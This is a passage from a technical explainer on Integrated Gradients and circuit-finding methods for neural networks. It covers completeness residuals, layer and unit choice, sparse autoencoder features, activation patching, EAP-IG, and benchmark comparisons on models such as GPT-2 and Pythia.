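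He ran the calculation in two ways. With recomputed routing, the router selected the experts again at every point on the path. With frozen routing, he used the experts selected for the actual input at every point, but the weights could still vary. The median residual with recomputed routing was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen routing, it was 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Frozen routing had the smaller residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200.

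The comparison is good evidence that changes of expert cause most of the residual, because the model, questions and target scores were the same. But we can't infer from it how much residual would remain with unlimited steps. If the jumps were the only source of error, the residual with recomputed routing would settle at a fixed value, but it had not settled by 200 steps. The residual with frozen routing was also still falling. The calculation used a low-precision number format, which may have added error.

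Nguyen saw similar behaviour in smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. He also reports that on some other architectures the recomputed residual is stable and the frozen residual is close to zero, as we would expect if jumps were the only serious problem.

Freezing the routing also changes the function being explained. The frozen model gives the same output as the original at the actual input, but its output at the baseline can differ because it still uses the experts selected for the actual input. The attributions then explain how the output would change if the selected experts stayed the same, and leave out the effect of switching between experts.

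The experiment scored input embeddings, so every router in the model could cause jumps along the path. For attributions to a hidden layer, only the routers above that layer can cause jumps. Routers below the layer would still affect conductance, because a change of expert there makes the induced path jump.

### Residuals in a diffusion language model

Nguyen also tested two versions of the diffusion model Steerling-8B. This model determines the order in which it fills in masked positions during generation. The attribution calculation reuses that order, so the discrete choices stay fixed along the path. The table gives the residual as a percentage of the output change.

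| Steps | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 128 |
| 8 | 88 | 72 |
| 32 | 47 | 74 |
| 128 | 26 | 27 |
| 256 | 18 | 21 |
| 512 | not run | 24 |
| 1,024 | not run | 15 |
| 2,048 | not run | 13 |

The residual generally falls as the number of steps grows, with two small increases in the instruction-tuned model. This is consistent with no jumps, but the residual had not reached zero when the experiment ended, so some of it may be permanent. Even with 2,048 steps, about seven times the upper end of the usual range of 20 to 300, the residual was more than twice the 5% that Sanyal and Ren allowed. Steerling and OLMoE differ in architecture, size and training data, so Nguyen compares only how their residuals change with the number of steps.

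### What a completeness check tests

To rule out a programming error, Nguyen ran the same code on a linear model, for which the correct attributions are known exactly. The code recovered them with a relative error below 0.00001. This is good evidence that it calculates gradients correctly and multiplies them by the right changes. But the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the test would not detect sampling at the wrong points on the path. A small nonlinear example, such as the product of two units with unequal changes, would test the sampling too.

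A small residual on the full model also suggests that the gradients and the output refer to the same target score, that both parts of the calculation use the same baseline, and that there are enough steps. It does not show that the code assigns each score to the right unit, because shifting the token labels by one position would leave the total unchanged.

It also does not test the rule for dividing the credit. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide the output change at each step among the features, using weights that add up to 1. Integrated Gradients corresponds approximately to weights proportional to the gradients, while a related method uses the squared gradients. Any weights that add up to 1, even random ones, give the correct total.

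A large residual doesn't make a ranking useless either. On OLMoE, Nguyen removed tokens in order of their attributions and measured how the target score changed. This order beat a random one for 91% of the generated tokens. When he started without the tokens and added them back in order, it did so for 78%. Beating a random order is an easy test, but the residual is a poor guide to how well a ranking does on it. The correlation between the residual and the advantage over a random order was only −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for adding tokens back.

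The residual is more informative if we calculate it separately for each interval along the path. We run the model at both ends of an interval and compare the actual change in output with the change that the gradients predict. If the output is smooth, the residual in every interval shrinks as the intervals get shorter. At a jump, the residual stays about the same size however short the interval becomes, so this comparison can find jumps that cancel out in the total.

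## What changes with the choice of layer

We can compute attributions at any hidden layer of a network. For the same input, baseline and target score, changing the layer often leaves the total attribution unchanged but can completely change which units and positions receive it.

### Equal totals at every full layer

A full layer is a set of activations that all information from the input must pass through to reach the output, so we can compute the output from these activations alone. In a transformer, the residual stream after any layer is a full layer if we include every token position. A single position usually isn't, because later attention steps can still use information from the others.

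Let $h^{(l)}$ be the activations of full layer $l$, and let $G_l$ be the part of the network above it. If the baseline activations $h'^{(l)}$ at every layer come from the same baseline input, then

$$\sum_j \mathrm{LIG}^{(l)}_j = G_l(h^{(l)}) - G_l(h'^{(l)}) = F(x) - F(x')$$

for every $l$. The right-hand side does not depend on the layer.

Suppose a prompt raises a logit by 6 in a language model with 32 layers. The total attribution at each layer is 6, and it would be 6 even at a layer that only copied its input, so we can't use a layer's total to judge its importance. Adding the totals would give 192, which counts the same change 32 times.

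The equality also holds only for the layer as a whole. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that if we reset only some of its units to their baseline activations, the change in output need not equal the sum of those units' scores.

To give layers different totals, we have to explain a different quantity. *IG-Lens* (2026) applies the model's final output step directly to the hidden state at one position after each of several layers, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability $f(h)$ for the target token at each depth. The method then integrates the gradient of $f$ from one layer's hidden state to the next, so by completeness each layer's contribution is the change in this probability since the previous layer.

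For example, suppose the probability is 0.01 at the baseline, 0.05 after layer 8, 0.60 after layer 16 and 0.90 after the final layer. Subtracting each probability from the next gives contributions of 0.04, 0.55 and 0.30, which add up to 0.89. Integration is needed only to divide a contribution among the hidden dimensions. The contributions measure how much more readable the answer becomes to the output step. An early layer could retrieve a crucial fact and still have a contribution near zero, if later layers have to convert the fact into a readable form.

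### Skip connections

A transformer's feed-forward network is not a full layer, because the residual stream bypasses it through what researchers call a skip connection.

Suppose the stream holds one number, $r$, the feed-forward network computes $m = 3r$, and the output is $(r + m)^2$. As $r$ goes from 0 to 1, $m$ goes from 0 to 3 and the output goes from 0 to 16. The table gives the layer Integrated Gradients scores for three choices of what to score.

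| Activations scored | Attribution to $r$ | Attribution to $m$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ and $m$ together | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| $m$ alone, with $r$ fixed at 1 | none | 15 | 15 |
| $r$ alone, with $m$ fixed at 3 | 7 | none | 7 |

Only the first row is complete, because $r$ and $m$ together form a full layer. The second row misses 1 of the 16, which is the output that $r$ produces when $m$ is zero. The separate scores for $m$ and $r$ add up to 22 instead of 16 because each includes the whole effect of their interaction. Conductance gives $m$ a score of 12 even when we score it alone, because $r$ changes along with it. That total is 4 too low.

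Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients` would compute the second row if we used it to score the feed-forward output. Its convergence delta would then have an absolute value of 1, even if the integration were exact.

Captum accepts a list of layers, but its documentation rules out lists in which one layer feeds another, so we can't fix the problem by listing both $r$ and $m$. We can instead score the stream after the addition, where the sum $r + m$ goes from 0 to 4 and gets the full 16.

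### Information moves between positions

Even at full layers, the scores of individual positions can change with depth. Suppose token 1 carries the number 3 and token 2 carries the number 5. A layer copies the 3 into an empty slot at position 2, so position 2 then holds both numbers. The output equals the copied 3, and the baseline is zero everywhere.

| Where we score | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
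|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying layer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After the copying layer | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All the credit moves from position 1 to position 2, although the output depends only on token 1. Position 1 still holds its 3 after the copying, but it gets no credit because no later step uses it. A score at a position in a deep layer therefore measures the contribution of whatever the network has stored there by that depth and still uses in later layers, rather than that of the original token there.

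Arora and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with versions in which only the number of the first noun differed, and scored how much each neuron contributed to the choice between "have" and "has". The highest score was 0.151 at the first noun and 0.516 at the second. Because the second noun was the same in both versions, the neurons there could differ only if attention had brought information from the first noun. The high-scoring neurons were generally in the middle layers at the first noun and in very late layers at the second.

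*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar transfer in the small language model Pythia-70M. In sentences that begin with phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", one of two routes to the main verb carries the information that "athlete" is singular to the end of the clause "that the managers like". The units this description is based on reproduced only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb form, so the model may use other routes too.

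*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that the hidden state at a period encodes a summary of the preceding sentence, and that information about a person or place with a long name is concentrated at the name's last token. A high score for a period in a deep layer may therefore reflect the preceding sentence more than the punctuation itself.

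*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this mixing across 408 sentences in BERT. For each hidden state, the study computed the size of the gradient with respect to each input token as a share of the total over all tokens. The input token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That token always had the largest share in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

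The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token about 1.7%. So even in the last layer, a position is much more sensitive to its own token than to a typical other one. A linear map trained on the last layer's hidden states could also pick out a position's original token from the sentence 93% of the time. But these results don't justify crediting the token with the position's score. In the two-token example, position 2 keeps its original 5, but the 5 contributes nothing to the output.

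Suzuki and colleagues tracked how information moves between tokens by applying Integrated Gradients from each layer of BERT to the next, explaining the next layer's hidden states. In one example sentence, contributions near the input came mostly from the same token and its neighbours. Around layer 4, contributions to the words "The firm's drop in net" came increasingly from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%". From layer 9 to layer 11, contributions were spread more evenly over the sentence. Because each step explains the next hidden state rather than the prediction, a large contribution may involve information that does not affect the prediction.

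We can trace a deep position back to the source tokens using the separate entries of conductance. In the two-token example, the entry for token 1 through position 2 is 3 and all the others are zero, which identifies both the source and the route. *DePass* (2025) instead splits every hidden state into a sum of components, one for each input token. It carries this split through the layers, then multiplies each final component by the output weights for the target token. This expresses the target token's logit as a sum of contributions from the input tokens.

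### Single dimensions depend on the axes

So far, we have given each position a single score, the sum of the scores of its hidden dimensions. This sum does not depend on the axes we use to describe the position's hidden state.

To see why, let $M$ be any invertible matrix and describe the same hidden state by new coordinates $u = Mh$. The upper part of the network becomes $\tilde G(u) = G(M^{-1}u)$, and its gradient is $\nabla \tilde G = (M^{-1})^{\top} \nabla G$. A small step $dh$ along the path becomes $du = M\,dh$, so

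$$\nabla \tilde G \cdot du = \nabla G^{\top} M^{-1} M\, dh = \nabla G \cdot dh .$$

The matrices cancel at every point of the path, so the position's total is the same in either set of coordinates. This holds for straight and curved paths, and for all positions at once if the new coordinates don't mix positions. Coordinates that do mix positions could move credit between them.

The scores of single dimensions can change a great deal. Suppose a position has the hidden state $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 3)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the output equals $h_1$. The scores are 1 and 0. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

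$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_1 = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new coordinates are $u = 4/\sqrt2$ and $v = 2/\sqrt2$. The output rises at a rate of $1/\sqrt2$ with $u$ and falls at the same rate with $v$, so their scores are 2 and −1. The scores still add up to 1, but the score for $u$ is now twice the actual change in the output and the score for $v$ is negative, although the network and the hidden state are the same.

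Scores for single dimensions are more meaningful when the network's structure distinguishes those dimensions from other directions in the layer. Inside a feed-forward network, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form what researchers call a privileged basis. A linear map then combines the neurons into the output that is added to the residual stream, and the axes of this output have no special relation to the nonlinearity.

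Arora and colleagues compared neurons inside the feed-forward networks of Llama 3.1 8B with dimensions of those networks' outputs. They selected the units with the highest Integrated Gradients scores, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output dimensions, and they suggest that the neurons' privileged basis is the reason.

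The equations support this interpretation. If all the neurons move together in a straight line, so does the output of the linear map, and by the argument above the two sets of units receive the same total credit. The neurons' credit is concentrated in fewer units. Arora and colleagues moved one unit at a time, so the totals in their experiment may not match exactly.

### Signed sums and absolute mass

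Layers with equal totals can still have large positive and negative scores that cancel in the sum. The absolute mass of a layer, $\sum_j |A_j|$, is the sum of the absolute values of its scores. Completeness does not determine this number, so it can differ between layers.

Suppose the input is $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, and the network passes it through three layers. The first has one unit, $x$. The second has two, $5x$ and $-4x$. The third adds them to give the output, $x$.

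| Layer | Scores | Signed total | Absolute mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5 and −4 | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second layer has nine times the absolute mass of the others, but it contributes nothing to what the network computes. If its units were $50x$ and $-49x$ instead, the mass would be 99 and the output would still be $x$. Absolute mass also depends on the axes. The 45-degree rotation above raised it from 1 to 3 without changing the network. A peak in absolute mass at some depth may therefore reflect cancellation between units rather than important computation. This matters for any measure of depth that weights layers by absolute scores, including in diffusion language models.

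Cancellation is common in practice. In the ablation test on their sentiment classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues divided the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values for each input. This ratio is 1 if all the effects have the same sign, and it is 1/9 in the second layer above. Most of the ratios were far below 1. These are effects of disabling filters rather than attributions, but the two correlated closely in this network.

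They also found that, across about 4,000 sentences, almost all of the 256 filters contributed either to positive or to negative sentiment, but not both. Positive and negative scores therefore cancelled mostly between different filters. Averaging one filter's scores over many sentences would lose little in this network, while adding up all the filters' scores for one sentence can hide most of the activity.

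The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters. If we sum over the dimensions within each position before taking absolute values, the result no longer depends on the choice of hidden axes, but positive and negative contributions within a position can cancel unseen. When the texts don't follow a fixed template, Marks and colleagues sum a unit's effects over all positions before averaging over examples. A unit that raises the target score at one position and lowers it at another could then drop out of the ranking.

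Which layers contain the units with the highest absolute scores also depends on the kind of activation. Arora and colleagues counted how many of the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units came from each layer. The top-ranked neurons inside the feed-forward networks were spread fairly evenly across layers, while the top-ranked dimensions of the feed-forward outputs were concentrated in the last two. In the residual stream, the top-ranked units were more often in later layers, and attention outputs had high scores in a few scattered layers. The model and task were the same in each case, so anyone claiming that a behaviour happens in the last layers has to specify which activations were scored.

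### The choice of unit

Within a layer, we can score single neurons or add up their scores to score a whole filter or token position. These sums keep the layer's total but lose detail, since a filter may score zero even though it has strong positive and negative effects at different places in an image.

Some models have units with a meaning fixed in advance. In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for measurements over time whose hidden units correspond to logical statements, for example that a room's temperature reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour. They apply Integrated Gradients to the activations of these units instead of the raw measurements, so each score belongs to a condition that people can read. The classifier has to use these concepts from the start, so this doesn't work for a model already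 trained in the usual way.

For ordinary language models, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations using a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It describes the hidden state as

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Along the straight line from $h'$ to $h$, feature $i$ gets

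$$(f_i - f_i')\int_0^1 \nabla G \cdot v_i \, d\alpha ,$$

and the error gets $\int_0^1 \nabla G \cdot (\varepsilon - \varepsilon')\,d\alpha$. The constant cancels. The scores add up to the full change in output only if we include the error.

A small reconstruction error can receive a large attribution. Suppose the hidden state is $(3,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the output is $h_1 + 5h_2$, which equals 8. The autoencoder has one feature, which points along the first axis and reproduces $(3,0)$, so the error is $(0,1)$. The error makes up 10% of the squared length of the hidden state but receives 5 of the 8 units of attribution.

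In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them in the attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. The researchers therefore treat the errors as units and score them alongside the features. They noticed that the errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the autoencoders were better, and suggest using this share to measure an autoencoder's quality.

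The case for sparse features is that people can interpret them and that a few of them can account for much of a model's behavior. Crowdworkers rated the features as much more interpretable than neurons. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But Marks and colleagues caution that an error term has many dimensions, so it isn't fair to count it as one unit. Their "neurons" included any dimension of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity acted on it.

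Arora and colleagues' results weaken the second part of this case. When they used neurons inside the feed-forward networks, much of the gap between neurons and features disappeared. Integrated Gradients still needed somewhat more neurons than features. Another attribution method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, reached nearly the full effect with about 200 neurons. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and require no extra training. However, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

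Units can also span many positions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* averages the hidden states over a turn of a conversation and finds sparse features in the average. A map of the model's computation then has units for each turn instead of each token, so it stays compact for long conversations. The average gives every token equal weight, so it may dilute information that the model gathers at a few tokens, such as periods.

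### From a region of an image to hidden neurons

When an attribution map highlights a region of an image, we may want to know which hidden neurons are responsible. A neuron's total conductance can be a poor guide, because contributions from different parts of the image can cancel. Suppose the hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output is $h_1 + 2h_2$. If both inputs go from 0 to 1, $h_1$ has a total conductance of 0 and $h_2$ has 2. But the whole attribution of $x_1$, which is 1, passes through $h_1$, where a contribution of −1 from $x_2$ cancels it.

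The patch scores of Lundstrom and colleagues avoid this problem. For neuron $j$ and region $S$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{S,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x_i')\,d\alpha .$$

The inner sum is the rate at which the neuron changes if only the pixels in the region move. Let $d$ be the list of pixel changes $x_i - x_i'$ with zeros outside the region, and let $\hat d$ be $d$ divided by its length $\|d\|$. At each of $N$ points $x^{(k)}$ on the line from baseline to image, the method runs the lower layers once more with a small extra step in that direction:

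$$\mathrm{Cond}_{S,j} \approx \|d\|\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(x^{(k)})\big)\Big[H_j\big(x^{(k)} + \tfrac{\hat d}{N}\big) - H_j\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big].$$

Lundstrom and colleagues recommend checking that $N$ is large enough by computing each neuron's scores for the region and for the rest of the image separately. The two scores should add up to roughly the neuron's total conductance.

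In their photograph of two traffic lights, they kept removing neurons past the top 1%, in order of their scores for the right-hand light. The attributions inside the region consistently summed to a negative number and those outside to a positive one. The network's confidence stayed high until they had removed about half of the layer. When they removed neurons in order of total conductance, the confidence fell quickly and both sums fluctuated before going to zero.

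A photograph of a fireboat gave a similar but less striking result. Removing the top 1% of neurons for the chosen region scattered the attributions somewhat, but they still focused on the leftmost water jets. Removing the top 1% by total conductance scattered them widely.

They also tested the method on a feature shared by many images, the heel of a sneaker. They trained a small classifier on clothing images, drew a box around the heel and averaged each neuron's score for the box over all the sneaker images. They then removed the highest-scoring neurons from the second-to-last layer. Over 64 test images, the average attribution inside the box initially fell while the attribution outside rose, and the gap persisted as they removed more neurons. This is better evidence than the results from single photographs, because the same neurons had a consistent effect across many images.

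However, Lundstrom and colleagues used Integrated Gradients both to choose the neurons and to measure how removing them changed the region, so the results support the claim that these neurons produce the highlighted region in the attribution map. To test whether they also carry the visual information in that region, we could alter the heel in the images and see whether removing the neurons makes the network less sensitive to the change.

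## How the scores compare with direct interventions

We can test a hidden unit's contribution directly by changing its activation and seeing how the output changes. Researchers use such interventions to check gradient-based scores. They also use the scores to choose which interventions to run, since a large model has too many units to test every one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts, which researchers call clean and corrupted, that differ in whatever we want to study. For verb agreement, they could be "The teacher" and "The teachers". We run the model on both prompts and record the activations. Then we run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one activation $a$ with its value from the corrupted run and let the layers above respond. If $m$ is the target score, the effect of the patch is

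$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{corr}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues use the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the target score. A large positive effect means swapping in this one activation makes "are" more likely relative to "is". However, there may be no prompt that produces the resulting mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

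Each patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids most of this work by assuming that the target score changes in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

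Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation in the model.

The estimates can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared them with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in these effects and were on average about twice as large. In the worst cases, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean value overestimated the total effect.

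Even so, the method was good at finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. On two of three tasks, it did better than the ACDC algorithm at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. ACDC patches connections one after another and removes those that don't matter.

### Adding gradients between the two prompts

Saturation can also make a single gradient far too small, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the corrupted and the clean activation:

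$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{IG}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a m\,\Big|_{a_{\text{corr}} + \frac kN (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})} .$$

(The published equation leaves out the factor $1/N$.) If only one unit moved, completeness would make the score equal to the true patching effect, given enough steps, but patching that unit directly would take only one forward pass. The method saves time by moving all the units of a sublayer together, such as all the outputs of one attention step. This makes it layer Integrated Gradients with the corrupted run as the baseline and the sign reversed, and its scores differ from patching effects when the units interact.

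On 30 sentences, estimates from one gradient were close to the exact effects for most sparse features and error terms, but they were too low in the first feed-forward network and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients improved the estimates considerably there. These components have the most nonlinear layers above them, which may explain why a linear estimate from one gradient fails.

Hanna and colleagues score connections instead of units. In their description of a transformer, the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and the input to each node is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. An edge $(u,v)$ is the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$, so patching an edge changes what $v$ receives from $u$ but not what other nodes receive. Let $z_u$ and $z_u'$ be $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs, and let $L$ be the negative of the target score. Edge attribution patching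 (EAP) uses one gradient, taken with respect to $v$'s input at the clean prompt $s$:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s).$$

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages that gradient while the input embeddings move from the corrupted prompt's, $e'$, to the clean prompt's, $e$:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac km (e - e')\Big).$$

Blending the inputs takes far fewer runs than blending activations. One run on a blended input gives a gradient for every edge in the model, so five steps take five runs. Marks and colleagues, who blend activations, have to treat each sublayer separately because changing one sublayer changes those above it. A 12-layer model has 37 sublayers if we count the embeddings and each layer's attention step, feed-forward network and residual stream, so five steps take 185 runs.

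With blended inputs, EAP-IG averages the gradient as internal influence does, then multiplies the average by the total change in activation, while conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. EAP-IG with blended inputs therefore doesn't satisfy completeness, unlike Integrated Gradients.

Two small networks show the differences. The first is the product network, with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x^2$ and the output $h_1h_2$. The second has one unit, $h = 4x$, and the output $\min(h, 1)$. The corrupted input is 0 and the clean input is 1. The table gives the drop in output that each method assigns to corrupting a unit. The last row is the average of the gradients at the two endpoints, multiplied by the change in activation.

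| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Saturated unit $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One gradient, at the clean input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over blended activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average over blended inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average of the two endpoint gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Scores from a single gradient equal the patching effects for both units in the product, because the output is linear in each unit while the other stays fixed. But a single gradient misses the saturated unit completely. Averaging gradients detects the saturated unit but underestimates both patching effects in the product, so we shouldn't expect integration to bring every score closer to its patching effect.

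### Tests on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues tested whether EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP. For each of six tasks, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small. They built circuits of different sizes by working backwards from the output, each time adding the edge with the largest absolute score. They ran the model on clean prompts with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit. Faithfulness is 1 if this target score matches the full model's on clean prompts, and 0 if it matches the full model's on corrupted prompts. They aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

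| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to", after a mention of Mary and John | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6; exact patching exceeded 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both trailed exact patching up to 500 edges but exceeded 0.8 |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
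| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" | EAP-IG's large lead grew with circuit size |

On every task, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. On verb agreement, EAP left out the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward network, and the circuit doesn't work without that edge. In smaller trials on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG also did better wherever the methods clearly differed.

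The evidence is mixed on whether better estimates of the patching effects explain this. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's estimation error was not consistently smaller, and any difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Both findings can be true because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For example, scores that were all half as large as the true effects would correlate with them perfectly despite the error.

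EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately than EAP-IG. But most edges hardly matter, and EAP-IG's top 50 or so overlapped more with the true top edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG works because it scores the few crucial edges correctly.

EAP-IG also allows target scores that EAP can't use. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It reaches its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the clean prompt is zero for every edge. The gradient is usually not zero at the blended inputs that EAP-IG uses.

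Marks and colleagues tested their scores by using them to repair a classifier. They trained it on activations from Pythia-70M to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then scored sparse features by the estimated effect of setting each one to zero, and a person removed the high-scoring features that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, profession accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while gender accuracy, which should be near chance if the classifier ignores gender, fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Removing neurons chosen with the help of balanced data raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%. These results depend on the choice of units and the person's judgement as well as the scores, but the person did use the scores to find features that the classifier relied on.

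### How much integration is needed

Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough to find faithful circuits, although Integrated Gradients on inputs usually takes 20 to 300. They tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks, and every setting above 2 gave similar, high faithfulness. They suggest that finding circuits may not require an accurate integral, and that a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

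They then tried a simpler method, which averages the gradient at the clean prompt and the gradient at the corrupted prompt, with no points in between:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\Big(\tfrac12\nabla_v L(s) + \tfrac12\nabla_v L(s')\Big).$$

EAP-IG did better than this endpoint average only on verb agreement. The endpoint average also did better than EAP-IG with two steps, which takes its gradients at the midpoint and the clean prompt. Both methods need the same number of gradients, so their results differed because of where they took them. The version with blended activations, which needs much more compute, was about as faithful as EAP-IG.

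The endpoint average is a crude approximation of the integral that uses the trapezoidal rule with a single interval. It gives the exact average if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path. The experiments therefore support using information from both prompts, but on most of these tasks the points in between added little. The experiments also provide little evidence about which path is best. At a full layer, the straight line between activations and the induced path have the same endpoints, so the endpoint average gives the same scores for both.

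Scores don't need to be as accurate for ranking units as for dividing credit among them. The endpoint average gives the saturated unit in the table a score of 2, although the output can only fall by 1. That score is good enough for deciding to include the unit in a circuit, but it overstates how much of the change the unit accounts for.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a standard comparison with four language models and four tasks. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, they define faithfulness as

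$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the clean and corrupted answers, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. They measure it for circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, and combine the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

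A high CPR means that the circuits strongly favour the right answer, even more strongly than the full model if $f$ exceeds 1. A CMD near 0 means that the circuits behave like the full model. The table gives the CMD for some of the combinations. The last column shows how well each method separates the edges of a known circuit from the other edges, in a network trained to contain that circuit. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

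| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
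| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, though others remain competitive. In the results of Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, it had a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task, but its CMD was better in four, worse in three and the same in four. Averaging gradients therefore reliably helps to find components that favour the right answer, but it is not much better for reproducing the whole model's behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly identify components that lower performance.

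Exact patching did not always give the best results, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that it measures the effect of each edge alone, while isolating a circuit means removing thousands of edges at once. As with single ablations, these separate effects don't add up when components interact, so they can be a poor guide to choosing a whole set of edges.

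The choice of baseline also affected scores on the benchmark. For the indirect-object task on GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with the corrupted prompt's activations as the baseline and 0.29 with average activations. The corrupted-prompt baseline has an advantage because the test also replaces activations with those from corrupted prompts. The tests on images similarly favored baselines that resembled the test.

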